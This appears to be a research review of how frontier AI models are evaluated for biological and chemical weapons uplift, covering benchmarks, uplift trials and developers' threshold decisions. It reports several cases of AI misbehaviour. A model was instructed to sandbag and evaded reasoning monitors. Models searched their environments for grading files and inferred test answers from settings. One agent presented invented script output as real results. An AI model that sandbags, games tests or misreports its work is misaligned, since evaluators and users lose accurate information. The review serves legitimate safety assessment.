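A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish a test from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. This matters for capability thresholds because a dangerous model could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could, and so get the same results as a harmless one.

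When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without being caught, the model evaded the monitors that read its written reasoning. This shows that undetected sandbagging is possible in principle, but not that Astra would do it unprompted. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Opus 5 found no sandbagging, which is mildly reassuring, but a monitor that misses well-hidden sandbagging would also find none.

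Recognising a test can also raise scores. During ABC-Bench's DNA design task, Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their computer environment for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, but found nothing useful. In an OpenAI test, the model had to pick out the one working protein among five candidates without knowing that there was only one. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

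An inflated score may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and annoy legitimate users, while a deflated score may lead it to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Sandbagging is therefore the greater concern when trying to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though the published evidence of models looking for answers has been more concrete so far.

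### Hands, materials and tacit knowledge

The main objection to all these tests is that making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Ho and Berg divide this objection into two parts. First, laboratory work requires physical skill, which people acquire through practice, and a written test can't measure whether a model's advice would improve a beginner's technique. Second, an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory and materials, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting notice. Existing tests hardly assess whether an attacker could get them.

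The objection also applies to OpenAI's tests of tacit knowledge. Knowledge that an expert can put into a multiple-choice question isn't tacit in the strict sense. These tests capture unpublished practical advice, which may be valuable but isn't the same as skill. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI accepted that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon.

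Ho and Berg think the objection is valid but that sceptics may overstate it. Expert virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge can be put into words, so a model that supplies it removes part of the barrier.

An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at every stage, so a model that provides better knowledge may raise it even without helping with skill or materials. But the increase is very small if the attacker's chance of having the skill and materials is close to zero, and written tests can't determine whether it is.

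In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments assume. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they list the elements that make such technical projects succeed, and they argue that language models can put all of them into words. They questioned three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, about a laboratory procedure relevant to making dangerous viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, developers' benchmarks create a false sense of security, and better ones would test each of the listed elements.

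The paper shows that a determined person without the usual training can sometimes do difficult technical work, so hands-on experience is not always essential. It is weaker evidence of how often such a person would succeed. One bomb-maker's success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and chemistry requires different skills from growing viruses. The conversations with the models also don't show that a novice could have followed the instructions or noticed when something had gone wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is more sceptical of the field's evidence and calls for more rigorous studies.

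The dispute affects how much weight to give a high score. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a model that gives accurate, patient guidance already supplies most of what a novice lacks, and today's scores are alarming. If physical skill is the real barrier, models with the same scores could give novices almost no uplift.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that the strongest evidence would come from experiments in which people do laboratory work with and without a model's help. It argues that benchmarks provide weaker but still important evidence, stronger than purely theoretical arguments. Benchmarks are also far quicker to run than laboratory experiments. Ho and Berg suggest that developers could run laboratory experiments perhaps every six months, since running one for every new model might cost too much.

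## What have trials with human participants found?

An uplift trial compares people who can use a model with people who cannot, so it measures the model's help more directly than a benchmark does. Organisers usually assign participants to groups at random, so that access to the model should be the only systematic difference between them. Trials have found large uplift on biology questions answered at a computer and mixed results for written attack plans. The one sizeable trial in a physical laboratory found no clear uplift, but it was too small to rule out a considerable effect.

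### The trials of early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported an early trial with GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The written tasks covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release.

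On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the effect was not large enough to be conclusive. If each arm had 25 experts, an effect had to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

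In RAND's exercise, teams played attackers planning a large-scale biological attack, and experts judged whether their plans were viable. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the final results, which RAND summarised as showing that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

The word "measurably" matters because the exercise had only 15 teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the exercise's p-value as 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise 64% of the time if the models had no effect. That is no evidence of uplift, but with so few teams, one talented or badly organised team could hide a real effect. The models also refused some requests,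 and an attacker might have found a way around those refusals. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, the researchers wanted to make future tests more sensitive by including more models and people. Both trials used models that are now more than three years old.

### Written plans

Anthropic has run its own trials to test whether its models help people write better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In May 2025 it reported results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model without safeguards. Plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those written with Sonnet 4 (1.7 times as high) and 63% for those written with Opus 4 (2.53 times as high).

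Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was just below the lower cut-off. But no model could have reached the upper one in this trial, because a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's 25%.

The result was also sensitive to individual scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that uplift trials of this kind have had as few as 8 to 10 participants. If one of nine people in the control group had scored 30 points lower, the group's average would have fallen to about 22%, and the ratio for Opus 4 would have risen to 2.9, above the lower cut-off. All the plans written with a model still contained critical errors.

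Anthropic's later trials included experts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it reported that biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those without one 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. The ratio of about 1.7 is lower than for Opus 4.5, but the newer model did not necessarily help less, because the ratio also falls when the control group does better or the task changes.

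In the largest planning trial, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, Gupta and colleagues tested a frontier model before its release with 527 non-experts across all four types of CBRN weapon. Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the field. Each participant received a profile of a fictional attacker with a budget, a target and an aim. The aim was to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which concerned smuggling material.

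One group wrote a plan with a search engine, a second wrote one with the model, and a third wrote one with a search engine and revised it with the model the next day. The trial therefore measured the model's help with both creating and improving a plan. Four to six specialists, who did not know whether a model had been involved, rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

The researchers confirmed "material" uplift only for radiological weapons and found none for biological or nuclear weapons. For chemical weapons, the model helped people revise the operational parts of a plan, such as avoiding detection, but did not improve the science. Reviewers nevertheless rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical plans written with its help, compared with 68% of the radiological plans and 19% of the biological plans. This suggests that expert-level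 instruction doesn't always give a non-expert a much better plan than a search engine would.

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be at least 10% of the scale, remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and appear in both new and revised plans. This strict rule reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. If the researchers corrected for 20 comparisons, for example, they would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation in the new biological plans.

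The radiological result is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, which no longer have thresholds for radiological weapons and whose biological tests would not have revealed this uplift. It does not show that they were wrong to drop the radiological thresholds, because an attack with 100 casualties is much smaller than the catastrophes their thresholds are meant for. Amazon trained the model further and updated its content filters before wider release, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

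### The laboratory trial of 2025

Earlier laboratory experiments involved ten people or fewer. In one, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with access to an AI model did somewhat better than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, and funded by the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston.

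All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but the organisers blocked their access to language models.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three resemble the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as their main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each came from.

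Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. That comparison is less trustworthy because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each arm.

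Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. They designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

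The same statistical model gives an estimate of 1.32 for completing the whole core sequence, again with an interval that includes 1. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks would wrongly imply that models make completing them all nearly three times as likely. The tasks differ, and a person who is good at one is more likely to be good at the next.

Participants with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA. An attacker who never finishes has no weapon, but this partial progress matters because someone who gets stuck late in a procedure might finish with more time.

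### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The result is easy to misread as evidence that models provide no uplift in the laboratory. Whether a trial can detect an effect depends on its power, the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Let *p*₀ be the success rate without a model and *p*₁ the rate with one. For 80% power and the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

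*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. If models doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, the calculation would be

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 353.

Hong and colleagues' trial had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and so needs fewer people. Even so, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

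The researchers had planned a stronger test. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each arm would have been enough to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were too high for both arms, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn a large share of novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether they doubled a novice's small chance of completing the core tasks.

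### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The trial's success rates may have been low because participants lacked practical skill, or because the models gave them bad advice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, which is choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them.

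In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many had also asked for wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 used a correct combination in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded at the task. That is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly, which suggests that most people failed at the lab work, but it is 41% of the 29 whose choices could have worked.

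If all 60 had started with the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice could have made a considerable difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift.

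The participants' experience also suggests that the models' advice was inadequate. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, so they could not have asked a model to look at their cells or equipment.

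### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published their study in the same month as the laboratory trial. They gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants could use several models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, while the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

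In the study, ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on the longer computing tasks, and most did only one.

Models increased participants' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 5% chance of a correct answer corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a probability of about 18%. The share of correct answers was therefore about three and a half times as high with models as without them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds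 ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which is well above 1.

Novices with AI models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On a test of routine molecular biology, the experts did better, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

On most tests, the models alone scored higher than novices who used them. In the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with models. Some novices presumably rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have helped them.

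The study's main weakness is that most of its evidence comes from the same ten people. Their hundreds of answers can show precisely how much models helped them, but not how much models would help novices in general. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. Still, the effect was so large, and appeared on so many tests, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

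### Why the results can differ

| Task | Without a model | With a model | Ratio | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Long virology task, with a key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
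| Novices' weapons acquisition plans (Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | Anthropic |
| Experts' written biology plans (Mythos Preview) | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | Anthropic |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 | Hong and colleagues |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | Hong and colleagues |

Most of these percentages can't be compared between trials, because some are average scores and others are the share of participants who succeeded. Still, the ratios tend to fall as the tasks move from answering questions to writing plans to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

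One reason is that a person at a computer can submit the model's answer unchanged, and the models alone scored well on most of these tests. In the laboratory, people had to understand the advice, notice any errors in it and carry out the steps by hand.

Another reason is that the internet helped more with some tasks than others. It was little help with the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the internet-only group did very badly. Growing cells is a routine technique that people can learn from videos, and 55% of the internet-only group managed it, so a model could multiply the success rate by at most about 1.8. The table's one computer task without any uplift fits this explanation, since the organisers gave every participant the most important scientific paper.

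The need for practical skill doesn't by itself explain the low ratio in the laboratory. Suppose 20% of people get correct advice from the internet and 60% get it from a model. If everyone who has correct advice can carry it out, 20% succeed without a model and 60% with one. If only one in ten of those people can carry it out, 2% succeed without a model and 6% with one. The model triples the success rate in both cases, but the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4.

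Lower success rates make the same ratio harder to detect. By the formula above, 20 people in each arm would be enough to distinguish 20% from 60%, but distinguishing 2% from 6% would take about 370. A laboratory trial can therefore miss an effect that a much smaller computer study would find easily. Wrong advice, by contrast, reduces the ratio itself. If models gave novices no better advice on assembling DNA than the internet did, even a very large trial of that task would find no uplift.

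Both studies can therefore be right. The models of 2025 helped novices a great deal with hard questions but much less with common laboratory techniques, and their advice on one crucial step was often wrong. How much of this gap remains as models improve depends partly on how much tacit knowledge misuse requires, which is disputed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

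### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results were published the following February, when the models its participants had used were no longer the best available. Any trial that takes months to run and analyse will have the same delay. There also seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts, although Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical level both concern what skilled people could do.

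No trial has followed anyone through a whole project. The laboratory trial supplied the building, equipment and materials, and treated each task separately, so participants never had to use the product of one task in the next. The planning trials covered more of the stages, but nobody carried out the plans. Specialists can estimate a plan's chance of success, but they have no successful attacks of this kind to check their estimates against.

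The participants were volunteers rather than attackers. Those in the laboratory trial had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined group might work for a year. More time could increase the model's advantage if novices learned to ask better questions, or reduce it if the internet group caught up. Real attackers would also have to work in secret, without a well-stocked laboratory, and probably without the safety training that participants received.

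Trials of this size are especially bad at measuring rare successes. With Tutor, the imaginary model, 50 novices in 1,000 could make a known weapon instead of one in 1,000. If 77 people had Tutor and 76 did not, the organisers could expect about four successes with Tutor and probably none without it. By the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, four successes against none would not be statistically significant, though five would. The trial would therefore have only about a one in three chance of detecting this fiftyfold uplift.

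## Which models have been judged to reach a threshold, and how was the judgement made?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced during 2025 that a model might have reached one of their CBRN thresholds. Each said it could no longer be sure that the model wasn't dangerous and added safeguards for that reason, though none claimed to have shown that it was dangerous. In 2026 the debate turned to a higher threshold, as Anthropic had to decide whether its best model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist.

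### Claude Opus 4

Under Anthropic's policy in May 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the ASL-3 protections, but had warned that a model in the near future might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections at that point, before any model required them.

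According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested the models with planning trials, questioning by experts, long virology tasks, a DNA-screening test and several sets of biology questions. The results were mixed. In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift was just within the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, so on that result alone the company could have kept the weaker safeguards. But the trial was small, and Anthropic later attributed its decision to use stronger safeguards to the model's improved performance across its tests.

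Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while saying that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed that standard. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, it later released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 under the same standard.

### ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI executives also said they expected forthcoming models to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by itself, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

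The test results were mixed. The model did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology questions, and it scored below experts on laboratory protocols and below their consensus score on tacit knowledge. SecureBio found it roughly as capable as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, when it failed to install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their invented results as the program's output.

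OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers outside their own field. An undergraduate would still need laboratory skill and critical judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set back a partly experienced person by months. Since the High threshold concerns novices, most of this suggests that the model was below it. But the experts saw a real threat in a resourceful, persistent novice.

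The deciding argument was that small improvements accumulate. OpenAI believed that a series of recent improvements could take a model across the threshold, even though each might look minor. If, hypothetically, each release raised a novice's chance of success by a quarter relative to the previous release, the chance after four releases would be 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times what it was. OpenAI considered its previous models to be already "on the cusp" of High, and the agent was slightly better.

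The argument is sound, but it doesn't identify which release reaches the threshold, and it applies at least as strongly to every more capable successor. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same designation shortly afterwards, in almost the same words.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's case is unusual because the company later reversed its position. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model had enough knowledge of certain CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold, which Google sets below its Critical Capability Level (CCL). The model gave uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys". Google needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL, and in the meantime it added safeguards supported by an internal safety case.

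The company based this judgement on multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions that specialists assessed, and extra red teaming by experts. It left open-ended chemical assessment to outside testers. To prevent misuse, it withheld the details of the threat models behind its evaluations, so readers cannot tell which stages the model helped with or how much those stages matter.

Google could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL). In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* stated that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met", but did not describe that analysis.

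Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it was newer than Deep Think and did significantly better on a set of laboratory questions. A change in the threshold probably explains much of this. When Google assessed Deep Think in August, a model reached the CCL if it could help a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols significantly enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event. In September Google replaced this with the current wording about additional expected harm at severe scale, which it considers better calibrated to the real world. Comparing the two verdicts could therefore give the false impression that Google's models had become less capable.

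The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro gives some support to a finding that the model did not reach the threshold. Expert red teamers found that it mostly saved time and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Outside testers thought it could help technically trained users with chemical and biological tasks, but found that it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web. Other outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

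Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices. Judging by its design and funding, this was probably the inconclusive trial that Hong and colleagues later published. The trial used an earlier Gemini model. Google kept its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though it had found the model below both thresholds. Google does not seem to have published a comparable report on its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

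### What "cannot rule out" means

Google includes a safety margin in its decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold, to account for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly.

A simple calculation shows why a precautionary designation can be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worth having when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. If the loss would be 50 times the cost, a developer should add safeguards at any probability above 2%. But it might want to be 95% sure before announcing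 that the model had definitely reached the threshold, so it should use a precautionary designation for probabilities between 2% and 95%.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer a provisional designation to a positive finding. Proof is hard to get, since the best available evidence short of an attack would be a large laboratory trial. Acting early also let Anthropic test and refine its protections before it was sure it needed them. Provisional designations are easier to withdraw, and Google has withdrawn its own. Companies are probably also reluctant to announce that their products help people make biological weapons.

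The objection is that the public learns very little about the danger from the designation. In the example, it would apply equally to a model with a 3% chance of being over the threshold and one with a 94% chance. It may also let a company look careful without admitting anything. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether the distinction meant Anthropic had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment.

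The designation can also give a company less reason to find out whether a model has actually crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company may analyse this question in less detail when adequate safeguards are already in place, because the answer matters less to its risk assessment. This is a sensible use of the company's time, but thirteen months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still found it difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model had reached its threshold for known weapons.

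Defenders reply that a developer that waited for proof would act too late. Fortune quoted one member of OpenAI's staff who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though he couldn't say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. The record of laboratory trials supports the defenders, since even the largest trial didn't settle the question, and the models it covered were out of date by the time its results appeared.

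This is a good argument for adding safeguards early, but it doesn't justify being so vague about the degree of doubt. A company could add the same safeguards and also publish its estimate of *p*, even as a wide range. A designation that leads to real safeguards costs money and inconveniences legitimate users, so it is more than the attempt to look careful that critics allege, though how much more depends on how well the safeguards work.

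### From exception to default

Anthropic's language became firmer in 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the CB-1 threshold for known weapons as "likely crossed" by the model, which Anthropic assessed in April. One reason, according to *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, is that the model's specific, actionable information could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still thought the risk of catastrophe was low, but this conclusion depended more on judgement because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the tests.

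By June Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof, writing that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Individual scores now had little influence on the decision. On one of the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored slightly below both the mark for notable capability and its predecessor, because it wrote shorter answers that skipped steps the graders were looking for. Anthropic did not regard this as a real decline in ability, and the result did not affect the designation.

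In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. It is easier to judge whether a model reaches CB-2 when the model is weaker overall than one the company has already placed below that threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 found in May that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 5 was also behind the frontier, and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that it gave limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

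In September, Anthropic changed its wording again and judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities. Previously, it had only treated a model as having them. The move from a precaution with Opus 4 to a positive finding took about sixteen months, and no laboratory trial of the newer models has been published.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattack capability, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra did not meet OpenAI's criteria for Critical in biology. It is presumably still rated High in biology, since it is more capable than the models OpenAI has already given that rating.

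xAI's approach produces a different kind of verdict. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a policy of refusing clearly harmful requests, with extra emphasis on those about CBRN weapons. Because xAI's criterion for release measured how often a model refused, meeting it was not a finding that the model lacked dangerous abilities.

| Date | Model | Developer's judgement | Stated confidence or basis |
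|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Released under ASL-3 as a precaution | Need for ASL-3 "not yet determined" |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | No definitive evidence; predecessors "on the cusp" |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | Treated as High | No definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; CCL undecided | Google later found the CCL not met |
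| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold and the CCL | Safeguards kept as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed | Many tests saturated |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 | Less capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 |
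| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 reached; below CB-2 | "Some uncertainty" |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Presumably High; below the marks for Critical in biology | Four tests of predicting experimental results |

### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be close to but below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In the same document, it stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

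The two statements are compatible, because CB-2 is about replacing a specialist and a model can help a great deal without doing that. Suppose a well-resourced team has a 2% chance of developing a novel weapon alone, 8% with the model and 20% with a specialist. The model quadruples the team's chance, but a specialist would add three times as many percentage points (18 rather than 6). Under the wording Anthropic had adopted the month before, such a model stays below the threshold. That may not reassure the public, since the model has still raised the chance of a catastrophe by 6 points.

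Anthropic's strongest evidence for placing Mythos 5 above the threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams, in scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that such a plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

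This comes close to testing what CB-2 describes. In one respect it is a harder test, because the generalists had to match specialists who also had Mythos 5. But there were only six teams, and if all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so nobody knows how far apart the two groups would have been without it, and the time saved is the graders' estimate. The task also stopped at a written plan.

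Mythos 5 did well on two computer-based tests. On Dyno Therapeutics' virus-assembly test, it had the best results of any model Anthropic tested. Unlike the others, it was not thrown off by misleading training data, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. In the other test, it had to work out how unfamiliar genetic sequences function and design better ones, and it performed about as well as the best of the 57 people who had tried the task. Biologists and chemists who questioned the model called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

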